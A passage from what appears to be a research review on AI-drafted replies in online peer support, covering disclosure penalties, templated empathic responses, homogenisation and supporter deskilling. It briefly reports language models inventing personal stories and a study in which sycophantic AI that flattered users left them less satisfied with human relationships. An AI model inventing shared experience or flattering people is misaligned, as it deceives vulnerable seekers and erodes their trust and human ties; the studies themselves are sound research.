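Perry's account also predicts that if empathy matters as a sign of future commitment, AI help should do less damage when neither person expects to hear from the other again. Nobody seems to have tested this. Many forum exchanges are like that, but on TalkLife, seekers were more likely to follow a supporter after an empathic reply, so some apparently hoped for more contact.

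### What readers assume when nobody mentions AI

The penalties described so far apply when readers know or suspect that AI helped, but often they do neither. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, had 647 American adults imagine getting an email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a friend, giving a colleague feedback or applying for a job. The study's title and instructions did not mention AI. After reading the email, participants learned one of three things about how Alex had written it, or nothing, and then rated Alex on ten traits such as sincerity and thoughtfulness. The averages below are standardised, so 0 is the average for all participants.

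| What participants knew | Average impression of Alex |
|---|---|
| Alex wrote every word | 0.39 |
| Nothing about how Alex wrote it | 0.43 |
| Either Alex or a chatbot could have written it | 0.13 |
| A chatbot wrote all of it and Alex changed nothing | −0.94 |

The first two groups did not differ reliably, so people who heard nothing about AI seem to have assumed that Alex wrote the email. Mentioning that AI might have been used made impressions moderately worse. Knowing that a chatbot had written everything made them far worse, by 1.69 standard deviations compared with the first group. This drop is several times the usual effect of an AI label on how empathetic a text seems, though the measures and designs differ. People seem to judge the person who passed off AI writing as their own more harshly than the writing itself.

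The researchers also inferred how likely the third group thought it was that a chatbot wrote the email. They took the formula from the discussion of PeerPen, *H* − *q*(*H* − *M*), replaced empathy ratings with impressions of Alex, and solved for *q*, which came to about 19%. They consider this too trusting, because 46% of participants had used a chatbot to write or edit a message in the previous two weeks.

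That comparison is misleading, since a person who used AI for one message may have written fifty others alone. On average, participants had used it for messages on 2.25 of the 14 days, or 16%, so a guess of 19% is not naive. Zhu and Molnar also point out that people may give a sender the benefit of the doubt because wrongly accusing someone of using AI would be worse than failing to notice it. The group that was told nothing was naive, because it made no allowance for AI.

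The published 2026 version adds a second experiment with 654 people, run seven months later with text messages, a dating profile and a social media post. Dolan (2026) reports in *People remain “blissfully ignorant” of AI use in everyday messages* that the results were the same. Participants who knew that AI had written the text thought the sender had put in less time and mental effort, and that the words reflected the sender's feelings less accurately. These judgments of mental effort and accuracy together accounted for the whole penalty. Molnar adds in The Conversation that people who often used AI were no more suspicious than others, though they judged disclosed use slightly less harshly.

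This may not contradict Rubin's finding that people suspected AI help on their own, because Rubin's participants were in studies about human and AI responders and had to answer a question about AI editing. Zhu and Molnar's experiment shows that merely raising the possibility of AI help can change people's judgements. A support platform that advertises a writing tool also raises that possibility for every reply on the site.

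### Why unaided writers can lose too

An invented example shows what happens once readers take AI into account. Suppose the man thinks that any given member is as likely to care about him as not. Without AI, 80% of caring members would write him a warm reply, and so would 20% of indifferent ones, out of politeness or habit. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, the probability that the sender of a warm reply cares is

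(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

With an AI tool, 90% of the caring members and 60% of the indifferent ones write a warm reply. If the man knows that a warm reply was written with AI help, it raises the probability that the writer cares from 50% to only 60%.

Now suppose that half the caring members and half the indifferent ones use the tool, and that the platform doesn't label any messages. Averaging the rates gives 85% for caring members and 40% for indifferent ones.

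| What the man knows about the sender | Caring members who write warmly | Indifferent members who write warmly | Probability that the sender cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had no AI help | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Had AI help | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| May have had AI help, with no labels | 85% | 40% | 68% |

If Ana writes every word herself, her reply now leaves the man 68% persuaded instead of 80%, a 12-point loss from what Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover. A member who did use the tool gains 8 points from the lack of a label, and so has a reason to keep quiet. Reliable labels would remove both effects.

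If the man behaves like Zhu and Molnar's uninformed participants, he will not make this calculation. He will go on assuming an 80% chance that the sender of any warm reply cares about him, and Ana will lose nothing for now. He will also be wrong more often, since 32% of these senders do not care about him. Unaided writers start to lose trust only when readers realize that other people's replies may be written with AI. In Hebrew University's *Why Human Empathy Still Matters in the Age of AI*, Perry warns that this is a "hidden cost" of running everyday messages through AI.

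People may look for other signs of effort. Communication researcher Nicole Ellison, quoted in Hindi (2026), says that a typo once suggested carelessness but may now suggest that the writer took the time to write. That sign is unlikely to last, because anyone can ask a model to add a few typos. Khadpe and colleagues expect people to use ever warmer language to get the effect that plain words used to have. That would be hard on support forum members like the PeerPen participants who already found it difficult to write anything warm.

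### Kinds of disclosure

"AI helped" can mean that a supporter used AI to fix her spelling or to write the entire reply. A platform could be more specific, but the studies have mostly tested vaguer disclosures.

| Disclosure | Possible wording | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | No label | Zhu and Molnar's participants assumed that a person wrote the message |
| AI is possible | "Members may use AI to write replies" | Being unsure moderately lowered Zhu and Molnar's participants' impressions |
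| AI helped | "Written with the help of AI" | Khadpe's participants found warm messages less convincing, and Reis's found medical advice less empathic |
| Who drafted and who revised | "Ana wrote this and AI revised it" | Liu's participants thought less of a friend's effort |
| Who decided what to say | "Ana chose what to say and AI helped with the wording" | Not tested in these studies |
| What the person did | "Ana read your post and spent six minutes on this reply" | Perry varied effort, but not as a label on an AI-assisted reply |

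Koko's notice was of the "AI helped" kind, and its users may not have understood even that much.

More detail about how AI was used does seem to matter. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, collected essays and stories from 407 people who had written alone, had ChatGPT polish their text or had it write the first draft. Another 786 people rated the texts, and about half of them were told how each had been written. Learning that ChatGPT had written the draft clearly lowered ratings of both essays and stories, and generally lowered them more than learning that it had only edited. Raters also disagreed more about the same text once they knew. Zhu and Molnar cite a similar result from Glikson and Asscher's experiment on apologies, where the penalty was milder if the sender had used AI only for translation or grammar.

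Calling a supporter's message a collaboration with AI may not make readers much more receptive to it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* describes 16 experiments on creative writing, with 27,000 participants, in which presenting the work as a collaboration with AI did not reliably reduce the penalty for AI involvement. Readers may need to know what the human contributed before they give any credit for it.

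The label saying who decided what to say is untested, but it is the most interesting one for peer support. Suppose a tool will not write anything until the supporter has read the post and typed a few notes. Fewer indifferent members would bother, so the rates of warm replies might be 85% among members who care and 30% among those who don't. A seeker who knew this could put the probability that the sender cared at about 74%, compared with 60% under the general label. The gain would come from the extra work, so the label would have to be true. If members could add "I chose what to say" by ticking a box, those who had only pressed a button to generate the reply would tick it too.

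For the same reason, a platform should probably not leave disclosure to its volunteers. The University of Arizona (2025) summarises 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people in which admitting to AI use at work reduced trust. People evidently gain too little trust by being honest to offset what they lose by having used AI. A tool that labels AI-assisted messages automatically would at least keep the most honest supporters from looking like the only ones who use AI.

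### Friends in stories and strangers on a forum

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short situations with invented characters such as Taylor, John and Alex, in which participants say how they would react. Several of the senders were friends, but participants lose nothing if an invented friendship disappoints them, and they are not in the state of a man who posts at one in the morning.

People could be more or less forgiving of AI help from a stranger than from a friend. An old friend owes a person some effort, and handing the job to AI can look like a failure to make it. Ana owes the man nothing, so if the alternative was silence, he may be grateful that she answered at all and forgive the help. But her reply is also the only evidence he has that she cares, while Taylor's friend can weigh one assisted message against years of kindness.

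Zhu and Molnar found the penalty for strangers too. But these strangers were applying to be the participant's nanny or data analyst, and an employer has good reason to care about an applicant's future conduct. The finding therefore provides little evidence about a supporter whom the seeker may never meet again.

A platform could learn more from real seekers without deceiving anyone. It would recruit seekers who agree to take part and supporters who decide what to say before a model helps with the wording. For each reply, it would randomly show either "written with AI help" or "Ana read your post and chose what to say; AI helped with the wording". Both labels would be true of the same reply, so any difference in how understood seekers felt, or in how often they wrote back, would come from learning that Ana had read their post and chosen what to say.

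## The fixed pattern in AI-written empathy

A seeker who has read enough AI-written replies may recognise the next one even without a label. Rob Morris said he learned to spot GPT-3's style on Koko this way. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, by Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), suggests this is possible because language models tend to make the same few supportive moves in much the same order, whatever the seeker's problem. The paper compares 3,265 replies by six models with 1,290 by people.

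### Ten supportive tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues call these moves tactics and distinguish ten. The seven that appear in the template have a letter in the table.

| Tactic | Letter | What the writer does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | Reacts with their own feelings | "I'm so sorry" |
| Paraphrasing | P | Restates the seeker's situation | "It sounds like you..." |
| Validation | V | Treats the feelings as normal or justified | "That makes sense" |
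| Empowerment | E | Praises the seeker's strength or worth | "You've got this" |
| Advice | A | Suggests something to do | "You could try..." |
| Information | I | Gives facts or resources | A helpline number |
| Reappraisal | R | Offers another way to see the situation | "It wasn't your fault" |
| Self-disclosure | – | Shares a personal experience | "That happened to me too" |
| Questioning | – | Asks for more | "What happened?" |
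| Assistance | – | Offers personal help | "I'm here for you" |

In the first study, 27 freelancers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 each answered 101 posts. Three raters divided the replies into phrases and labelled each phrase with one tactic, counting several pieces of advice in a row as one. All three labelled the same 100 replies to check their agreement, which averaged 0.78 out of 1, and one of them labelled the rest.

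The raters agreed less on the order of tactics, which matters for a claim about sequences. A reply contained about 10.6 tactics, and turning one rater's sequence into another's took 3.68 changes on average. Some of these disagreements don't matter, though, because certain tactics, such as paraphrasing and validation, are interchangeable in the template.

The second study used 1,000 other Reddit posts. For each, the researchers took the most upvoted reply of at least 100 words and had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3 write their own. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled all the replies. In a test on the first study's replies, it was good at identifying advice and self-disclosure but weak on validation and reappraisal, so the second study's figures are less reliable.

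### The template

The short form of the template is

X? (P/V)+ (X/E)? (A/I/P)+

A question mark means the item may appear once or not at all. A plus sign means one or more of the bracketed items appear, in any order. A reply can open with an expression of feeling. It then paraphrases and validates, perhaps adds another expression of feeling or some encouragement, and moves on to advice, information and more paraphrasing.

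A model might answer the man who missed his promotion like this: "I'm so sorry (X). You were passed over again and can't tell anyone at home (P). Anyone would find that hard (V). It took courage to apply again (E). You could ask your manager what the panel wanted (A). Many employers give feedback to candidates who ask (I). This one decision doesn't define your career (R). Try to get some sleep tonight (A)."

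The first six phrases run X, P, V, E, A, I, which fits. The longer template adds two more rounds, each with (V/X/E/R)+ followed by (A/I/P)+. A reply also counts if it ends exactly where an earlier block ends, so the whole sample fits the longer template after one extra round.

| Writer | Fits the short template | Fits the longer template | Share of a fitting reply that the longer template covers |
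|---|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 88.1% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 92.1% | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | 91.1% | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Hired writers | 61.0% | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| **Second study** | | | |
| GPT-4o | 71.9% | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 87.9% | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen3 | 61.9% | 59.9% | 81.1% |
| Reddit members | 11.7% | 6.4% | 90.3% |

A reply can fit the short template without giving any advice, because paraphrasing appears in two of the template's blocks. One example is "That's really hard. It sounds like you're carrying this alone." The template also has to match only the start of a reply, and in the first study it covered just 50% to 60% of the text of the AI replies that fitted. The longer template is therefore a better test. The second study tests it more fairly, because the researchers had built the template from the first study's replies. In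 that study, the models still followed the longer template far more often than Reddit members did.

However, the hired writers fitted the short template about as often as Qwen3 did. They may have learned the pattern in their psychology training, or a few may have used AI, which the researchers could not rule out. Ordinary people seem to use it much less. Kumar and colleagues found a similar sequence in 12.5% of the conversations on their practice platform, close to the figure for Reddit.

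In the first study, readers rated the models' replies between 4.14 and 4.20 out of 5 for empathy, and the hired writers' replies 3.71. The template may explain the difference, as Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest, but the models' replies also differed from the hired writers' in polish and choice of words. A better test would compare replies by the same writer that do and don't follow the template.

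### The missing stories

The template does not include self-disclosure, questions or offers of personal help. In the first study, no AI reply included a personal experience, while 17% of the hired writers' replies did. In the second study, 68% of the Reddit replies included one.

The gap between the two groups of people probably reflects why they were writing. A freelancer paid to answer ten or more strangers will have lived through only a few of their problems, whereas a forum member can scroll until they find a post that resembles their own life. The 68% is probably high even for a forum, because the researchers chose long, popular replies, and stories make replies longer.

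Saha, Jain and colleagues (2025) found the same absence on a larger scale in *Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries*. They had models answer 24,114 posts from 55 mental health communities on Reddit. GPT-4 Turbo used words like "I" and "my" 70% less often than members did. In a sample of 50 posts that the researchers read closely, members also asked follow-up questions, while most of the AI replies acknowledged the person's difficulties and then offered support and information without asking for clarification.

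Models sometimes invent personal stories, as Goel and colleagues found with LLaMA, and leaving a story out is better than inventing one. But researchers disagree about whether the omission is a fault. Gueorguieva and colleagues count self-disclosure as a way to show empathy, while Kumar and colleagues consider turning the conversation to oneself a mistake, and their coach discouraged it. A story can take attention away from the man, but it can also show him that somebody else was passed over twice and got through it. Members of peer forums say they value advice from people who have been through the same thing. A drafting tool can't supply that experience, but it could ask Ana whether she has such a story before it writes anything.

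### Better replies and a more uniform forum

Readers in these studies judge one message at a time, so their ratings can't register that the next message will be much the same.

An invented example shows how this can mislead a platform. Suppose there are twelve useful points that someone could make to the man. Every AI draft makes the same four. Each unaided member makes only two, chosen at random. A judge who compares single replies will prefer the draft every time. But the expected number of different points in *n* unaided replies is

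12 × (1 − (10/12)<sup>*n*</sup>),

which is 2 for one reply, 3.7 for two, 5.1 for three and 7.2 for five. Any number of drafts still gives him four. From the third reply on, he gets more from the unaided members, although each of their replies is worse. No single supporter has a reason to stop using the drafts, because each one improves her own reply by using them.

Real drafts vary more than this, since they paraphrase different posts and give different advice. The loss also depends on how many replies a person reads. A seeker who would otherwise get one clumsy answer, or none, loses nothing if the only answer follows a template. Regular members, including the many who read threads but never post, are most likely to notice the pattern.

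Research on other kinds of writing supports the general idea. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) summarises earlier work in which AI help could improve individual texts while making people's texts more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays in which each additional human essay added more new ideas than each additional GPT-4 essay, much as in the example.

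The most direct evidence on peer support comes from Saha and colleagues, who represented the meaning of each reply as a point in space and measured how far the replies lay from their common centre. The AI replies were 57% closer to the centre than members' replies, a very large difference (*d* = 1.21). The AI replies' greater length may explain some of this, because averaging over more words tends to pull a text towards the centre.

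Using several models might not restore much variety. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), 25 models each gave 50 answers to the same open-ended prompts, and a typical group of the 50 most similar answers came from about eight models. But Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that comparing these answers with answers to unrelated prompts was too easy a test. Much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt, although some remained after they allowed for this.

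### Prompts and newer models

The instructions in the template study may have produced part of the pattern. In the first study, Gueorguieva and colleagues prompted the models to act as a peer supporter and write an empathic reply of 100 to 150 words. A reply like "That's rotten, how are you holding up?" is too short, so a model has to add something, and advice is an obvious choice. The hired writers were told to write as a close friend, at any length. The Reddit members had no instructions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the writer from the effect of the task.

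A platform could change its prompt, for instance to ask for two sentences and a question. Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompting reliably made models' answers more diverse. But in the study of admissions essays, changes to prompts and settings did not remove the concern about sameness. Neither study covered comforting messages, so a platform would have to test the new prompt on its own posts.

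All six models are also well behind the best now available. Kumar and colleagues tested some newer ones, having GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each play the supporter in 100 conversations on their platform. They then scored how much each message differed in meaning from the most similar message in another conversation, where 0 means no difference.

| Who wrote the supportive messages | Average novelty |
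|---|---|
| The four models | 0.178–0.203 |
| People with the best 10% of conversations | 0.349–0.382 |
| People chosen at random | 0.440–0.441 |
| People with the worst 10% of conversations | 0.450–0.486 |

Newer models' replies are thus still much more alike than people's, at least when many conversations come from one model. The best human supporters were also more alike than the worst, so some convergence probably comes with doing the job well, since there are fewer ways to acknowledge the point of a post than to miss it. But skill alone doesn't explain why the models were far more uniform than even the best people.

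The second half of the template, the advice, may be changing. In Gueorguieva and colleagues' first study, between 89% and 99% of each model's replies gave advice. In the second, which used later versions from the same model families, the share was about 55% for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 and 81% for Qwen3, although the posts and the labelling method had also changed. A reply that validates and paraphrases without advising can still fit the short template. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) calls restraint with advice a universal blind spot of the models it tested, though Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.53 on restraint there, not far below its 9.58 for validating feelings in a specific way. How much advice a model gives seems to depend on the model and the task, so the 2026 template may not end the same way as GPT-4 Turbo's.

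### Human helpers also use scripts

Crisis lines also teach their volunteers a pattern. Counsellors at Crisis Text Line, an American text-message support service, complete 30 hours of training in recommended strategies, according to *Balancing Objectives in Counseling Conversations* (2020). *Adapting from Downturns* (2026) describes that training as standardised.

Althoff, Clark and Leskovec (2016), in *Large-scale Analysis of Counseling Conversations*, studied 80,885 conversations at a text-message crisis service. They found that the conversations shared five stages: introductions, presenting the problem, exploring it, looking for solutions and saying goodbye. They then compared the 40 most successful counsellors with the 40 least successful, judged by how often texters said afterwards that they felt better.

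The successful counsellors used more of the stock moves. For example, they checked their understanding with a phrase like "that sounds like..." in 12.6% of their responses to a texter's first account of the problem, compared with 4.1% for the others. They also thanked texters more often for opening up. Yet their wording was less standard, and fewer responses to similar situations resembled theirs. This is a correlation, and texters rated only 19% of conversations, but it suggests that a counsellor can follow a script and still adapt each response to the person.

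Althoff and colleagues measured how similar the wording was, not the order of tactics, so their finding doesn't show that good counsellors avoid templates in Gueorguieva's sense. The order of tactics looks rather similar in the human script and the AI template, since both go from understanding the problem to solving it.

The difference is that the texter can respond along the way. A conversation at Crisis Text Line averages 25 messages, so the counsellor can ask what happened, read the answer and change course before suggesting anything. The AI template fits the whole progression into one message. In the first study, questions appeared in at most 11% of any model's replies, so most of the advice came before the seeker could correct the paraphrase. A forum reply has to stand alone more than a text message does, but Ana can still ask a question and come back for the answer.

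### Do readers tire of it?

Gueorguieva and colleagues expect people to notice the pattern only after several encounters. ChatGPT users do seem to have tired of some of its stock phrases. Entrepreneur reports that people felt "infantilized" by reminders to take a breath and that some cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI announced in *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) that it was cutting back on such language. Many of the complaints came from people who wanted information and were not upset, so they may be weak evidence about seekers in distress. The change may also be fairly shallow. OpenAI's example of the improvement is a reply about dating that used to begin with "you're not broken" and now begins by saying that a lot of people struggle with this. Gueorguieva and colleagues would probably label both as validation.

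Better evidence comes from a longer experiment, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), in which about 2,000 British adults talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal workings to make its replies warmer and more encouraging of a relationship, or colder and more formal. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. About half of the change came from people losing interest in the warm versions and half from their growing to like the cold ones. People also felt less understood as the month went on, and this decline was faster with the warm versions.

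Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences overstate how much people will like warmth in the long run. That is a good reason to doubt that a half-point lead in a single rating would last on a forum. However, they varied warmth, not the order of tactics, and their participants knew throughout that they were talking to an AI.

In contrast, *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) found that people who used an AI for social and emotional purposes perceived 35% more empathy in it by the end of the study, a larger rise than in a comparison group. The rise was largest for ChatGPT, which had started with the lowest score. Its users may have expected little at first and been pleasantly surprised, in which case their ratings could still fall later.

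Exposure might also change what people think of human replies. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people who spent three weeks getting personal support from an AI that flattered and agreed with them became less satisfied with their real-world social interactions. They also became nearly as likely to take a personal problem to the AI as to close friends and family. Flattery differs from the template, but both rely heavily on validation. If seekers come to expect heavily validating replies, Ana's plain "Again? That's rotten" may disappoint them more than it would have before.

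None of these studies tests the template itself. To do that, researchers could send participants a reply to a new problem every few days, giving half of them templated replies and the other half replies that make similar points in varied forms. People who read only one reply should rate both kinds equally. If participants then rated the templated replies lower than the varied ones by the tenth reply, repetition would be the likely cause.

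## Whether supporters defer to drafts or learn from them

A forum fills up with templated replies only if supporters send AI drafts mostly unedited. The template hardly matters if Ana rewrites every draft, or if she picks up a few ideas from the first twenty and then stops asking for more. But if she gets used to accepting whatever the tool drafts, the template matters a good deal, and she may struggle to write replies herself when the tool is down.

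### Telling deference from good judgement

Researchers have to infer whether supporters let drafts replace their own judgement. They can count how often supporters send drafts unchanged and how often they send poor ones. They can also take the tool away after a while and see whether supporters' own writing has become worse or more uniform.

The share of drafts sent unchanged is the easiest measure to collect, but it can mislead. Suppose one draft in ten has a serious flaw, such as a false claim of shared experience. A careful supporter sends 90% of the sound drafts and 10% of the flawed ones unchanged. A careless supporter also sends 90% of the sound drafts, but 80% of the flawed ones. Their overall rates are 82% and 89%, so they would look similar in a platform's click logs, even though the careless supporter sends eight times as many flawed drafts.

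People who accept most suggestions can still write much of the text themselves. *Supporting Without Taking Over* (Bui, Salavath and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study of creative and argumentative writing in which people accepted 72.3% of the suggestions they asked for but wrote 72.6% of the final text on their own.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) instead measures how closely the final text resembles the suggestion. One of its measures is Jaccard similarity, the number of different words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. If Ana's reply and the draft each contain 40 different words and share 16, the similarity is 16/64, or 0.25. Anyone who comforts the man will probably write "sorry" and "promotion", so the figure means little without a comparison group that never saw the draft. Compared with such a group, seeing a suggestion made people's texts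 more similar to it, most of all when the suggestion responded directly to the task. But high similarity doesn't show whether the writer was lazy or had been persuaded.

The HAILEY and Singapore studies recorded whether people used or changed the suggestions. Neither study included deliberately poor suggestions to test who would notice them, or asked people to write again without the tool.

### What copying does to the sender

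Deference might also affect what a supporter feels. For *Do We Feel Less when AI Feels for Us?*, Kuhr and Stavrova (2026) asked 267 adults to respond to four scenarios in which a close friend was in distress. Each participant copied an AI message for one friend, chose among several for another, edited one for a third and wrote to the fourth without AI. After each message, they rated their compassion, empathy, mental engagement, closeness to the friend, effort and confidence.

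People who copied had the lowest ratings, and those who chose among messages had only modestly higher ones. Editing did not differ significantly from writing unaided, but the conference abstract gives no effect sizes, so editing could still have lowered ratings modestly.

Most research on AI and empathy measures what the reader perceives, so this evidence about the empathy the writer feels is unusual. It suggests that offering Ana three drafts to choose from would do little to keep her involved, although the choice might make her feel in control. Getting her to change the draft would do more.

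The experiment does not show that people defer to drafts, because the researchers told them to copy. It also relies on self-reports, and someone who has just pasted in a message may reason that she can't have cared much and report less compassion than she felt. Everyone used all four methods, so participants could easily notice the comparison and perhaps give the answers they thought the researchers expected.

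Among people who edited a message, those who changed more of the text reported more compassion, closeness and engagement. Each person edited only one message, so this compares different people and does not establish that editing produces compassion. Those who care more may take more trouble over a draft. A scenario may also remind someone of a friend's real illness, which would give them both stronger feelings and more to say. The random assignment supports the narrower conclusion that asking people to edit leads them to report more compassion than asking them to copy. It is unknown whether making more changes adds to this effect.

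An experiment could test whether editing a draft increases compassion by varying how much work the draft needs. Some people would get a draft with one gap to fill in their own words, and others would get the same draft with five gaps. If the second group felt more compassion, the editing would be the likely cause. Gaps would be better than mistakes, since a draft full of mistakes might annoy people.

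### When a machine has already comforted someone

Ana could also leave the comforting to AI altogether. Shastry and Gray's (2026) conference abstract, *Go Cry to Gpt*, reports four preregistered studies in which people who saw AI as capable of empathy were more willing to leave the emotional work to it. The preprint, *Go Cry to GPT*, calls this "empathy offloading". Its first study found the correlation, and its second found that changing people's view of AI changed their willingness to offload. In the third and fourth, people who learned that someone had already received support from a language model became less willing to empathise with that person, made less effort to take their perspective and offered fewer empathic responses. The conference abstract also reports that people spent less time comforting others.

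None of this involved a drafting tool, and some of it may be reasonable. A man who has talked his disappointment through with a chatbot may need less from Ana, just as he would if five members had replied before her. A comparison group told that a friend had comforted him would show whether people step back because a machine helped or because anyone did. Either way, a platform that adds an instant machine reply to every post should check whether its volunteers then write less.

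Inzlicht and colleagues raised a larger worry in 2024, that outsourcing empathy might weaken people's ability to empathize, as heavy use of GPS may weaken their ability to navigate. They also thought AI might help people express empathy when bias or fatigue gets in the way. *Empathic AI Will Undermine Human Kindness* is more pessimistic, arguing that people will stop both seeking empathy from each other and giving it. Shastry and Gray's results concern willingness at one moment. Supporters who rely on drafts may still be able to empathize without them, but only testing them without drafts would show whether they can.

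### What happens in other tasks when the AI goes away

Researchers have run that kind of test on arithmetic and studying. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of fraction problems. Half the participants had an AI assistant with access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

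Part of that gap may come from how the researchers excluded weak participants, since a weak participant with an AI could pass as competent. They corrected this in a second experiment by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. A small harm remained after a session of about 15 minutes.

The effect was concentrated among people who said they had mainly used the assistant to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for people who had asked for hints or clarification. People chose how to use the assistant, so this gap doesn't by itself show that coaching is better than drafts. The 37 people who said they had not used it solved 89%, well above the 77% in the control group, although neither group had any help. These two groups must have differed in some way that the easy pretest missed.

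Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit instead. They had 211 students spend up to 35 minutes learning about an unfamiliar topic and writing an essay on it, with or without AI. A week later, they all took a test and wrote a second essay on the topic without help. Students who had been allowed AI scored 3.9 percentage points higher on the test, and graders rated their second essays 0.24 standard deviations better. Their first essays were no more alike than those of the control group.

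Here too the benefit seemed to depend on how students used the AI. Those who had it explain things kept their advantage, while those who had it write for them handed in better essays on the day but had no advantage a week later. The second group was only 9% of the AI users, about seven students by my estimate, so this result is suggestive at most.

Contractor and Reyes also mention research on an AI drafting tool for patent lawyers, which is closer to Ana's case. Senior lawyers later did better work without the tool, but junior lawyers did not. Perhaps an expert can see why a draft is good and remember it. Most peer supporters are more like the junior lawyers.

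People may still learn to comfort someone from examples more easily than they learn fractions that way, because a phrase like "that must be crushing" fits many posts, while an answer of 7/12 doesn't help with the next problem. Five of the 15 people who tried PeerPen told Kim and colleagues that it had shown them things they would not have thought to say, and one had picked up "new phrases, new terms which suits the situation". But PeerPen showed them what to change without explaining why, so they had to work out the principle themselves, and nobody tested afterwards what they had learned.

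### Coaching, and who marked the work

The best evidence that AI can improve unaided replies comes from the 2,904 conversations on the practice platform Lend an Ear. Kumar and colleagues randomly assigned people to an AI coach, two short videos by a human expert, both, or neither. Everyone then had two more conversations without AI suggestions for wording.

A language model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 on three things to do (encouraging the other person to say more, validating their feelings, showing understanding) and three to avoid (giving unsolicited advice, talking about oneself, dismissing feelings). The overall score is the sum of the first three ratings minus the sum of the last three, so it ranges from −12 to 12.

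To decide who had really improved, the researchers divided each person's change in score by the amount of change that measurement error alone would typically produce:

*z* = (average score after training − score before) / standard error of the change.

They counted a *z* of 1.96 or more as a reliable improvement. If nobody had changed, about 2.5% of people would still reach that threshold by chance.

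| Training | Reliably improved | Reliably declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Videos | 9.0% | 1.6% |
| AI coach | 21.6% | 0.4% |
| AI coach and videos | 26.3% | 0.4% |

The control group did about as well as expected by chance, so practice alone had no measurable effect. The 21.6% may understate the improvement, because the test is strict and someone can improve noticeably without passing it. On average, the coach raised scores by 2.9 points.

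The coach and the scorer were both GPT-4o and used the same framework, so participants were learning what the scorer rewarded. To check whether readers would notice the difference, Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare pairs of conversations without seeing the scores. These readers chose the higher-scoring conversation 73% of the time when the gap was five points, but did no better than chance when it was one point. The researchers estimate that an observer would prefer the coached conversation about two-thirds of the time, but their own fitted curve gives about 58% for a gap of 2.9 points, close to the modest advantage that judges gave HAILEY.

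Coached participants did not start to sound much more alike. They used one of the coach's full example phrases in only 1.3% of conversations, although about a quarter contained a three-word fragment such as "it sounds like". The opening-and-advice template did not become more common. By the third conversation, messages from people who had both the coach and the videos were slightly more similar, but the drop in novelty was 0.024, about a tenth of the gap between typical human supporters and language models.

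The training experiment also helps explain why a supporter might defer to a draft that is worse than her own reply. People in the experiment expressed less empathy than they felt, and their ratings of their own empathy had almost no relation to their scores. If Ana can't tell how her own reply comes across, she has little basis for comparing it with the draft.

Kumar and colleagues measured general empathy only before the training, so they did not test whether coaching makes people care more. Kuhr and Stavrova measured feelings but not the quality of the writing. A method of help could do well on feelings and badly on writing quality, or the reverse.

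### Practice without feedback

Louie, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?*, tested a training system called CARE with 94 novice counsellors. Each held a ten-minute text conversation with a simulated patient, practised with a second for 20 minutes and then talked to a third. During the practice, half could see AI feedback on each message they sent, with an explanation and an alternative reply, while the other half practised without feedback.

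| Share of messages with | Practice alone | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Strong empathy | −9.6 points | +5.4 points |
| Strong reflections of what the patient said | +1.4 points | +3.7 points |
| Strong questions | +2.4 points | +6.6 points |
| Poor suggestions | −5.9 points | −5.5 points |

Empathy fell significantly after practice alone and rose, though not significantly, with feedback. The difference between these changes was large (*d* = 0.72), and the feedback very probably caused it, since it was assigned at random.

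It is less clear that practice itself made people less empathic. The third patient was less forthcoming about feelings than the earlier ones, so everyone had less to respond to and more reason to ask for information. This could explain much of the fall in empathy, though it doesn't affect the comparison between the groups, since both met the same patients. Louie and colleagues also suggest that people learned from how the simulated patients reacted. The patients resisted advice, so people gave less of it, but they did not react differently to empathic messages, so people had no reason to keep writing them.

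People who practised alone still became more confident in their listening skills. Greater confidence is therefore weak evidence of learning, including when users credit it to a writing tool.

Software scored the messages, and it agreed with experts' labels on empathy about 81% of the time. The researchers trained this software and the feedback model on the same collection of expert comments. As with HAILEY and Lend an Ear, the tool taught people to meet roughly the standard by which the study then judged them. That is fair if the standard is a good one, but the study included no patients who could confirm that it was.

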